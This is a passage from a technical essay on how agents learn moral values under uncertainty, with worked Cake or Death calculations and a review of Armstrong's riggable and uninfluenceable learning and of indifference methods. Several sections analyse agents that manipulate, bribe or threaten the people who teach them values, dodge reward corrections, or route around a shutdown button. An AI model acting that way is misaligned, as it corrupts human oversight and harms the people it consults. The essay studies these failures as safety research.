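| Published: ask first | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Object arrives even if robot is lost: long route | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Object arrives even if robot is lost: short route | −4 | 6.5 | 1.25 |
| Object arrives even if robot is lost: ask first | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.35 |
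| Object is lost with robot: long route | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Object is lost with robot: short route | −18 | −7.5 | −12.75 |
| Object is lost with robot: ask first | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

If the object arrives even when the robot is lost, asking is the best policy at even odds after all, by 0.15, and it remains best for any q between about 0.38 and 0.95. If the object is lost with the robot, there is no dilemma, because the long route is better whatever the person prefers and her answer could not change the choice of route. The example therefore works only if the robot can get the pet out of the room before the fire destroys it.

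Another gap is that the robot's policies depend on whether there is a fire, but the printed observations contain only the two answers and an empty observation. Suppose that the robot could not see the fire and thought it 50 per cent likely. If the object always arrives, the long route would be worth 5.6 and the short route about 5.63. Asking what the person prefers would be worth about 6.43, because her answer would now change the robot's route, and much more would be at stake in that choice. Asking adds only 0.15 if the robot knows there is a fire and nothing if it knows there is none, but 0.8 if it does not know. A model that handled moral uncertainty and uncertainty about the fire separately could underestimate the value of asking.

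Abel and colleagues add that an agent of this kind will not pay too much for information. It would not, in their example, perform horrible medical experiments on people to learn whether such experiments are wrong. The model does not guarantee this. Suppose that an agent is 90 per cent sure that each experiment is worth −100 and 10 per cent sure that each is worth +20. It has a hundred opportunities and nobody to ask, and the first experiment would settle the question. The plan to experiment once, and to continue only if experiments turn out to be right, is worth

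0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 × 20 = 110.

Never experimenting has a value of 0, so the agent would experiment. It weights a terrible harm by its probability, like any other harm, and enough later opportunities can outweigh it.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

These problems can be solved by hand because the agent asks at most one question. The number of possible plans grows very quickly as problems get longer. With three actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan has to choose an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, possible plans. A ten-step plan has to cover 1,023 situations.

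Some methods avoid checking every plan, but no known method is fast on every problem. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding an optimal policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists for PSPACE-hard problems.

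The proof that no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP matters less in practice if the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 200 steps adds less than 0.001 to the total. If an error that small is acceptable, the planner can ignore those steps, which leaves it with the finite-horizon problem.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) concludes from these and similar results that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is probably right if "perfect" means choosing the best policy in every possible problem within a reasonable time. But the results concern the worst cases, and Stenseke accepts that prior knowledge and simpler descriptions of a problem can make planning much more practical.

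In general, planning remains hard even when the hidden moral standard never changes. Chades, Carwardine and colleagues (2021), in *MOMDPs*, studied decisions about protecting the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, using a model in which one of several candidate descriptions of the situation is correct throughout. They showed that finite-horizon planning in such models is still PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in PSPACE. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) reports the same kind of hardness for agents that face one of several MDPs without knowing which.

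Planning is easier with few moral hypotheses. Golowich and colleagues describe it as straightforward when the agent sees the ordinary facts and doesn't know which of two reward functions applies, because a single number between 0 and 1 then captures all its uncertainty. If a planner rounds every credence to a whole percentage, it has to consider 101 possible moral beliefs for two hypotheses, 5,151 for three and about 4 trillion for ten. Adding hypotheses therefore quickly increases the computation needed for planning.

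### What approximation puts at risk

Abel and colleagues want approximate solvers with bounded error, so that an agent "never strays too far from optimal ethical behavior". But according to Golowich and colleagues, even getting within a fixed distance of the best value is PSPACE-hard. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) conclude that designers must choose between such guarantees and efficient computation, unless some widely held beliefs about complexity are false.

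Guarantees are possible for restricted classes of problems. Golowich and colleagues found an approximate planner for cases in which any two different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations at every step. Its running time is quasipolynomial, roughly n raised to the power log n for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps, far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ of an exponential method but still far too many to run. Cake or Death does not meet the condition, because baking a cake produces the same empty observation whichever standard is correct.

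*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that, whatever the hidden state is, a guess based only on the latest observation can be right with at least some fixed probability ρ. An agent that sees all the ordinary facts and has m moral hypotheses meets this condition with ρ = 1/m, since picking a hypothesis at random is right that often. The running time grows steeply with m, because 1/ρ appears in an exponent. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on what the agent observes, so using it here would require extending it to rewards that the agent cannot see.

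Faster planners for these restricted problems may exist. Golowich and colleagues argued that theirs could not be improved much, but their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, so the argument no longer works. The PSPACE results still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

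Even a good error bound applies to the expected total reward, so it can allow a small chance of a terrible act. A policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best could include a one in 100,000 chance of an act that reduces the reward by 1,000. Approximation errors can also stop a planner from asking when it should. In Burning Room, with the recalculated values, asking beats the long route by only 0.15, so a planner with a larger error might never ask. In Cake or Death, a planner that looks only one step ahead gives asking a value of 0 and killing a value of 1.5, so it would kill three people even though it could ask a reliable adviser.

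Solvers have improved most at looking further ahead. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing planners that choose actions while running tend to do poorly when they need to look more than 15 steps ahead. Its solver handled robot navigation and manipulation problems that needed up to 3,000 steps, with states described by up to 35 numbers. On some of these problems, it succeeded several times as often as competing solvers. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025) describes a solver that handled a helicopter rescue problem of about 150 steps. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) describes one that ran many calculations in parallel and found near-optimal solutions at least 20 times as efficiently as an earlier parallel solver.

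Liang and colleagues gain much of their speed by changing the problem. The designers supply a default policy, called the reference policy, and the agent loses reward for departing from it. The best policy for the changed problem chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference policy) × exp(η × its value),

where a larger η weakens the pull of the default. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this policy can differ from the best one for the original problem. In robot navigation the difference may be a slightly longer path. In Cake or Death it could be much worse. Suppose that the companion has just answered "cake", the default is to bake or kill with equal probability, and η is 1. Baking is worth 1 and killing 0, so the agent kills with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 27 per cent, although it knows that killing is wrong.

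A penalty of L = 10 for wrongful killing would lower that probability to about 0.002 per cent. A default that almost never kills would also help, but designers who chose it would be making part of the moral judgement they wanted the agent to learn.

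## Learning what is right without steering the answer

In the POMDP version of Cake or Death, asking is worthwhile because the correct standard is already fixed and the companion's answer reveals it. Armstrong devised the problem to expose a fault in other designs, in which the answer determines what the agent will value. Such an agent must already have values when it asks, because an agent that valued nothing would have no reason to do anything, including learn. If it can also predict what people will tell it, it may prefer answers that leave it with values it can easily satisfy.

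An agent that learns values from people could steer their answers, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection. It could choose whom to ask, question people when they are tired, or use leading questions. People react differently to diverting a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, so the agent could describe whichever case gets the verdict it prefers and generalise from that verdict. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

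### The choice formula

Armstrong's agent, as before, gives each action a the score

Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w),

which has three terms.

- P(w | e, a) is the probability of world w, given the agent's evidence e and the assumption that it takes action a. A world includes what the agent does and hears.
- u(w) is the score that the utility function u gives to world w.
- P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is the correct utility function in world w. The blog post *Cake, or death!* gives the example of being 99 per cent certain that murder is bad, in a world where every programmer the agent asks says so.

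The third term alone defines how the agent learns values. Armstrong's two versions of the problem show what happens when designers get that term wrong.

### Judging later acts by present values

The agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it gives each standard a probability of 0.5. There are three possible worlds: it asks and hears "cake", it asks and hears "death", or it does not ask. If it asks, it will follow the answer.

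In the naive version, the designers replace P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), which depends on the agent's present evidence and its action but not on the answer. This probability is 0.5 in all three worlds, so one cake scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent thinks the two answers equally likely, so asking scores

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.

If the agent does not ask, it kills three people, which scores 1.5. It therefore does not ask.

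The agent counts a cake as worth only half a point because it judges its later acts by its present values, even though it would be certain that baking was right by the time it baked one. With the original term restored, asking scores 2, as in the POMDP.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar failure on a small grid. An agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past a user would correct the reward function. An agent that foresees this correction and judges the result by its current reward function avoids the user and collects rocks.

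### Avoiding an answer it can foresee

The correct formula does not prevent the second version, which Armstrong calls sophisticated Cake or Death. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will be certain that baking is right and will bake one cake, which scores 1. If it does not ask, its credences stay at 0.5 each and killing three people scores 1.5, so it again does not ask.

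If the agent could instead make three cakes or kill one person, asking would score 3 points and not asking would score 1.5. The agent would then give up as much as 1.5 points to get someone to say "cake".

The fault is that the agent's values change when it hears an answer, but not when it learns what the answer would be. A comment on *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* compares this to a child who thinks taking a cookie becomes wrong only when her mother says so. She knows her mother would say it is wrong, so she takes the cookie without asking.

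A reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested that the problem disappears if each world also specifies what the programmer would say if the agent asked. An agent that predicted the answer "cake" would then know which kind of world it was in, whether or not it asked.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Ordinary Bayesian beliefs do not have this fault. Suppose an agent will soon learn whether o is true, and h is any hypothesis. The average of its possible later credences in h, weighted by how likely each is, is

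P(h | o)P(o) + P(h | not o)P(not o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not o) = P(h).

The average of an agent's possible later credences, weighted by their probability, equals its present credence. In the tiger problem, for example, hearing one sound moves a belief of 0.5 to either 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5.

Armstrong requires the same of moral credences. For every utility function u and every action a,

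E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

He calls this rule conservation of expected ethics. An agent that follows it can still learn a great deal, since a question can move its credence in baking from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided that it thinks the two answers equally likely. In the sophisticated case, asking moves the expected credence from 0.5 to 1, which breaks the rule. An agent that obeyed the rule would already be certain that baking was right, so it would bake a cake and score 1 whether or not it asked.

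The rule does not cover statements that combine morality with ordinary facts. Suppose that either cake or death is easy to produce and the other is hard, so the agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. It will find out which is easy before it acts. If it thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the moral value, it plans to choose the easy one and expects to score 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will choose the hard one and score 1. It would therefore avoid hearing the statement if it could.

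This does not break the rule, because cake is as likely to be hard as easy. The agent's expected credence in baking is 0.5 whether or not it listens. The change appears only when the two cases are separated. If cake is easy, listening moves the credence from 0.5 to 0, and if cake is hard, from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

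An agent that knows what the source would say must then already have a credence of 0 in baking, given that cake is easy. It would choose the hard option without listening, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the source.

In the version described in *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, the hard task succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and overhearing the statement cuts the agent's expected score from 0.275 to at most 0.1. The post concludes that the agent would rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker. One reader objected that bad news lowers any agent's expectations without giving it a reason to silence the speaker. That is true when the news reports an existing fact, but here the hard task becomes right because the agent hears the statement.

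Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and thought that "every fact" might be too strong to be useful. Adding a separate desire to learn would bring back some of the original problem. For instance, an agent that wanted to be certain of its values might avoid anyone likely to dispute them.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies these failures in a more general setting. In the paper, a learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history of actions and observations. It can have the following properties.

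- It is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities.
- It is unriggable if, at every point, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on.
- It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment. For an environment μ, this means P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | history).

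In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier, so becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the parent says "banker", while becoming a doctor earns 1 if the parent says "doctor". If the child knows that her parents agree but not which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, and she would learn the same fact from either parent.

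If each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, because neither choice of parent makes "banker" more likely. The child can still influence it, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom she asks. If she knows in advance that they would answer this way, the process is riggable, because she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask.

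Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Over a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policies. The counterpart can be artificial. In the example of the independent parents, when both parents say "banker", one such counterpart sets the reward to 1.5 times the banker's score minus half the doctor's.

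An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose an agent plays white at chess if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins, without changing which side it will play. The process is unriggable because each colour's victory still has a one-half probability of being the one rewarded. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This breaks the conditional form of Armstrong's rule, because if the coin lands heads, reversing lowers the probability of a reward for white's victory from 1 to 0.

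Riggable processes can also make an agent waste reward. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and that asking her mother reduces her reward by 1 under either reward function. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. Yet under either reward function, asking her father would have been better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss under every reward function it might learn. A process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling of its reward functions (one that preserves weighted averages) would make the best policy accept such a loss.

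The researchers tested the parent example on a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other, and the father is closer than the mother. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gives each career a probability of 0.5 until it hears an answer, then accepts the first one it hears. The counterfactual agent uses the reward function it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother, whatever it actually does. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and ran each setup 1,000 times.

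| What the agent expects the parents to say | Standard agent's policy | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit mother, then take money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Take money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Take stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask father | 5.2 | 2.45 | Ask mother: 5.0 |
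| Both the same, either equally likely | Ask father | 5.2 | 5.2 | Ask father: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents because either would tell it to become a doctor. It expects 4.9 but gets −0.1 by the standard both parents would have given it.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent could write its own note, but that would not change what people would have written. The method requires designers to choose a default policy, and in the experiment that choice made the mother's word the correct standard. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may ignore a real correction if people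 would not have made it under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs, by contrast, is almost certainly riggable.

### Does a hidden state remove the problem?

In the hidden-state model, no action can change the correct standard u, and the agent's beliefs about u follow Bayes' rule. If the prior and the observation model are right, learning is uninfluenceable and conservation of expected ethics holds automatically. It also holds conditional on any fact the agent's action does not affect, because the same derivation applies. Everitt and colleagues find that, under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to affect what people tell it is to make their statements more informative. That motive can still be dangerous, since the agent might forcibly interrogate someone.

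Everitt and colleagues point out that, because the agent never sees its true rewards, it cannot correct a wrong observation model from data.

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an agent that infers a person's goals from her behaviour would manipulate her into confirming whichever goal was easiest to achieve. In the comments, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replied that an agent with a single consistent model would not do this, even if the model were wrong. Taylor's example was an agent that assigns a 40 per cent probability to a person liking heroin. Giving it to her is worth 5 if she likes it and −5 if she does not, and withholding it is worth 0. The agent assumes that, with or without the drug, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will say truthfully whether she likes it.

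Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The agent expects her to say "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A "yes" would raise its credence that she likes heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and a "no" would lower it to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14. The average of these credences, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 0.4. In reality the drug might make almost anyone say "yes", but the agent does not know this, so it cannot plan to exploit the effect and withholds the drug.

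Now suppose that the agent uses a second model to predict behaviour, and this model correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say "yes". The agent still uses the first model to interpret her answer. It is certain that giving her the drug will produce a "yes", and it treats that "yes" as 80 per cent reliable. Its expected credence rises from 0.4 to 0.73, and giving her heroin scores

(8/11) × 5 − (3/11) × 5 = 2.3.

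The agent therefore gives her heroin. With one correct model, the "yes" would not count as evidence, so the agent's credence would stay at 0.4 and the value of giving her heroin would still be −1.

Designers could end up with two models by accident, though Christiano called using two strange and Taylor knew of nobody who had proposed it as a way to learn values. An agent can learn from experience to predict people's answers better, while its rule for interpreting those answers stays as the designers wrote it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar danger in training. Honesty may still be the best policy when evaluators make random mistakes, but an agent that learns what causes the mistakes may exploit them.

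Armstrong answered that one consistent model could cause the same harm. Suppose an agent assumes that people always know and say what they want. It learns that a person refuses heroin if someone asks her first, but wants more once she has had some. Under a reward function that fits both facts, heroin is good for her if she gets it before anyone asks. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* argues more formally that in theory such an agent only updates its beliefs, but in practice its first action determines which goal it will serve.

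In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, the two sides largely agree. Rohin Shah claims only that an optimal agent will not rig its learning relative to its own prior, and he accepts that a bad prior or update rule can still cause bad behaviour. The post also describes how some riggable processes can look Bayesian. For example, an agent might start with even odds on cake and death, then update on whatever the programmer says. This rule ignores how likely the programmer would be to say "cake" under each standard, and how the agent's own conduct might affect the answer.

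The assumption that u never changes is reasonable for moral truth, but less so if "correct" means whatever a particular person currently thinks. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps. Judging everything by Bob's original views would prevent this, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which of a person's views should count, and each either risked undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

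### Indifference to value change

Armstrong's other proposal does not use credences in utility functions. The agent maximises one utility function, u, until a signal tells it to switch to another, v. The signal passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. If the signal gets through, the agent's objective becomes

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C.

The first expectation is the agent's expected score under v if it switches. The second is the score it would expect under u if the device blocked the signal. C is the sum of the constants from earlier switches. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not it switches, so it has no reason to prevent the change or cause it.

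In the sophisticated case, the agent's current utility function gives equal weight to cake and death, and the agent expects a utility of 1.5 if nothing changes. If it asks, it will switch to valuing only cake and expect 1 from baking. The adjustment makes the total 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid the answer.

But the indifferent agent has no reason to seek the answer either. If it does not know what its companion will say, asking is still worth 1.5, whereas in the POMDP it is worth 2. If asking carried a penalty of even 0.01, the indifferent agent would kill three people without asking. People would have to tell it the answer unprompted before it acted. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning. This would disturb the agent's indifference, but they could calculate by how much.

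Indifference also makes the agent plan as if its values will never change. Suppose it knows it will switch from valuing u to valuing v tomorrow, and it can increase u by 2 now or by 3 next week, but not both. It waits, and then never acts, because by next week it no longer cares about u. It would also sacrifice any amount of v for a tiny gain in u before the switch.

The agent also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers the signal, and it might dismantle it for parts. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, applied a simple form of indifference to a shutdown button and found it brittle. Once the system reaches the button, it expects the same reward whether or not people shut it down, but it can also take a route that avoids the button. The system accepts the risk of shutdown if the detour would slightly reduce its reward, but takes the detour if that would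 slightly increase its reward. People can then no longer stop the system if it is faulty.

On Everitt and colleagues' grid, an agent that ignores coming changes to its reward function does not avoid the user, and so ends up collecting diamonds. An agent that treats the correct reward function as hidden, and knows that the user is trustworthy, goes to the user as soon as possible. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs in an agent that tries to learn the hidden reward function but ignores the possibility that people might change how it learns. If its observation model were wrong, people could replace the model without resistance from the agent, but they would have to discover the error themselves because the agent would have no reason to report it.

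## Moral testimony as noisy evidence

An agent that treats the correct moral standard as hidden will learn it properly only if its observation model is right. In Cake or Death the model was trivial, because the companion never made a mistake. Human advisers do make mistakes about ethics, so an agent that consults them has to decide how far a statement such as "that would be wrong" should change its beliefs, and whether it was worth asking for.

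### The weight of a statement

Moral testimony is someone's statement that an act, rule or outcome is right or wrong, taken as evidence. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to it in terms of odds. For a hypothesis h and a statement s,

P(h | s) / P(not h | s) = [P(h) / P(not h)] × [P(s | h) / P(s | not h)].

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the adviser was to make the statement if h is true than if h is false. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, whether h is true or false, has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in h, or odds of 1 to 4, and the adviser says h is true, the agent's credence rises to 0.5, or even odds.

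Some advisers favour one verdict. Suppose that a strict hospital ethicist condemns 95 per cent of the procedures that are wrong and 60 per cent of those that are acceptable. Her condemnation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, and raises an agent's credence that a procedure is wrong from 0.5 to 0.61. Her approval has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 in favour of the procedure being acceptable, and raises the agent's credence that it is acceptable from 0.5 to 0.89. If she condemned every procedure, her condemnation would have a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence.

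The ratio must also account for dishonesty. If an adviser judges correctly 90 per cent of the time and, independently, reports her judgement truthfully 90 per cent of the time, her statements are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

### When advice is worth asking for

The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before acting. For a free answer s and a single later choice of action a, it is

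Σₛ P(s) maxₐ E[R(a) | s] − maxₐ E[R(a)].

This is never negative if the agent's model is right, because the agent can always ignore the answer. As with listening for the tiger, it is zero if no answer would change what the agent does.

The calculations in this section extend Abel and colleagues' version of Cake or Death and do not come from their paper. Suppose the adviser is right with probability q, which is at least 0.5, and the agent starts at even odds. If she says "death", the agent kills three people, as it would have done without asking. If she says "cake", baking is worth q and killing is worth 3(1 − q), so the agent bakes only if q is above 0.75. Following her advice is worth 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 3q = 2q, and killing without asking is worth 1.5. The value of asking is therefore the larger of 0 and 2q − 1.5.

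| Adviser's reliability, q | Baking after "cake" | Killing after "cake" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time can convince the agent that baking is probably right, but the agent will still kill. The required reliability depends on the stakes. If wrongful killing earns −2, baking and killing are equally good at even odds, so any adviser who is right more than half the time is useful. If it earns −10, the agent bakes by default, and only an adviser who is right more than about 79 per cent of the time could persuade it to kill.

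If each question carries a penalty c, asking one adviser is worthwhile only if the adviser's reliability q is above 0.75 + c/2. In Burning Room, c is 0.5, so the threshold is 1 and even a perfect adviser would leave the agent no better off.

Two weak advisers can be useful together. Suppose that each is right exactly 75 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If both say "cake", the odds on baking are 9 to 1 and the agent bakes. Otherwise it kills. Both say "cake" with probability 0.5625 if baking is right and 0.0625 if killing is right, so the plan is worth

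0.5 × 0.5625 + 0.5 × 3 × (1 − 0.0625) = 1.6875,

which is about 0.19 more than killing at once. A third adviser of the same kind would add nothing, because a vote of two to one for cake makes baking and killing exactly equal. A fourth would raise the gain to about 0.29.

An agent that evaluates one question at a time would never ask the first, because that answer alone is worth nothing. One that plans ahead can also save money by asking the second adviser only if the first says "cake". This happens half the time, so the agent pays for 1.5 questions on average. Consulting the advisers is then worthwhile at any price below 0.125 per question, compared with about 0.094 if the agent has to pay both in advance.

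If the second adviser copies the first with probability k and otherwise judges independently, the pair is worth 0.1875 × (1 − k), which is zero when she always copies. The agent does worse if it fails to notice the copying. Suppose each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and the second always copies the first, but the agent treats them as independent. When both say "cake", it calculates a credence of about 0.84 and bakes, though the correct credence is 0.7. Its policy is worth 1.4, less than the 1.5 it would get by killing without asking. Advisers who share a religion, a teacher or a newspaper may in effect copy each other even if they have never spoken.

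Abel and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when its teachers disagree. They suggest making one person responsible for all the teaching, or learning everyone's preferences and maximising some combination of them. If the teachers are giving evidence about a hidden standard, the agent could instead multiply their likelihood ratios. If advisers are independent, one who is right 90 per cent of the time and says "cake" outweighs two who are right 70 per cent of the time and say "death", because 9 is more than (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4. The credence in baking is then 0.62, but the agent still kills because baking needs a credence above 0.75.

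### Advisers of unknown reliability

An agent will rarely know q. Suppose it thinks an adviser is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent of the time. She now asserts a hypothesis to which the agent gives a credence of 1 per cent. A 90 per cent adviser would do so with probability

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108,

and a 50 per cent adviser with probability 0.5. The chance that she is the reliable kind falls from 50 per cent to 0.108 / 0.608, or about 18 per cent. The agent's credence in the hypothesis rises only to 2.3 per cent. If it had known that she was 90 per cent reliable, it would have risen to 8.3 per cent. On the next unrelated question, the agent should treat her as 57 per cent reliable, down from 70.

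If a speaker asserts three unrelated hypotheses that the agent holds at 1 per cent, the agent's credence that she is reliable falls to about 1 per cent. If she instead asserts one hypothesis that the agent holds at 99 per cent, it rises to 64 per cent. Updating this way is sensible when the agent's starting credences are good. But an agent that started with the moral certainties of a slave-owning society would, by the same calculation, distrust abolitionists and trust slave-owners.

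### Checking an adviser without an answer key

A weather forecaster's reliability is easy to measure, because anyone can check whether it rained. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that nobody can test a moral adviser this way, because marking the adviser's answers to controversial questions would require working out the right answers by one's own moral reasoning. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, quotes this argument and replies that it would also count against trusting other people's eyesight or mathematics, since nobody can check those without using their own senses or doing some mathematics. The lack of an independent check is also no reason to prefer one's own judgement, which is equally hard to verify.

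Sliwa adds that an adviser need only be reliable on the question at hand. There can be reason to think an adviser is reliable if she has made good judgements before, has thought about the issue, or has no stake in it. This is plausible for a person choosing which friend to ask, but an agent needs a number for q, and these reasons do not provide one.

Designers could test advisers on easy cases, such as whether torturing someone for fun is wrong. A bad score would disqualify an adviser, but a perfect score would be little evidence of good judgment on the hard cases where the agent needs advice.

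Rates of agreement can do better. Suppose that three advisers answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, make independent mistakes, and are as likely to err when the right answer is "yes" as when it is "no". Advisers i and j then agree with probability qᵢqⱼ + (1 − qᵢ)(1 − qⱼ). Let mᵢⱼ be twice that probability minus 1, which equals (2qᵢ − 1)(2qⱼ − 1). It follows that

(2q₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃.

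If the first two advisers agree on 74 per cent of the questions, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The first adviser is therefore 90 per cent reliable. The same method, which needs no answer key, gives 80 per cent for the second adviser and 70 per cent for the third.

The method assumes that advisers do better than chance and that their mistakes are independent, and no amount of agreement can confirm either assumption. On yes-or-no questions, advisers who were right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree as often as advisers who were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. If all three advisers learned the same prejudice, the method treats it as the correct answer and underrates anyone who doesn't share it. Independence is a much less reasonable assumption for three people who grew up in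 the same place than for three thermometers.

### Verdicts, principles and reasons

So far each statement has named a hypothesis directly, but advice is usually less direct. At the women's refuge, the robot has lied to the man looking for his former wife, and it gives equal credence to three hypotheses: protective lies are right, lying is never right, and one may lie only to people who have no right to the answer. The table lists several comments a member of staff could make, with the assumed probability of each comment under each hypothesis, in the order above, and the resulting credences.

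| Statement | Assumed probability of the statement | Protective lies | Never lie | Right to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "You were right to lie to him" | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Principle: "Never lie to someone with a right to the answer" | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reason: "It was right because he had no right to know" | 0.2, 0.05, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

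The verdict rules out a ban on lying but cannot separate the other two hypotheses, which give the same answer about this man. They would give different answers about a police officer with a warrant whose questions put the woman in danger. The principle separates those two hypotheses but does not rule out the ban. The reason partly does both, because it includes a verdict and identifies the feature of the case that matters.

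Reasons can also contain ordinary facts. "It was right because a court has ordered him to stay away" gives the robot information about the man that it may be able to check. The robot can use both this information and the verdict to update its belief over pairs (w, u).

Testimony can also be about whether a familiar concept applies. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it outside obvious cases. Jones thinks Peter should take the word of the women who call a man sexist, even when he cannot see why. Their testimony changes his belief about where his principles apply, not the principles themselves. Sliwa compares recognising such cases to reading X-rays, which improves with practice, so one person can be much better at it than another who holds the same principles.

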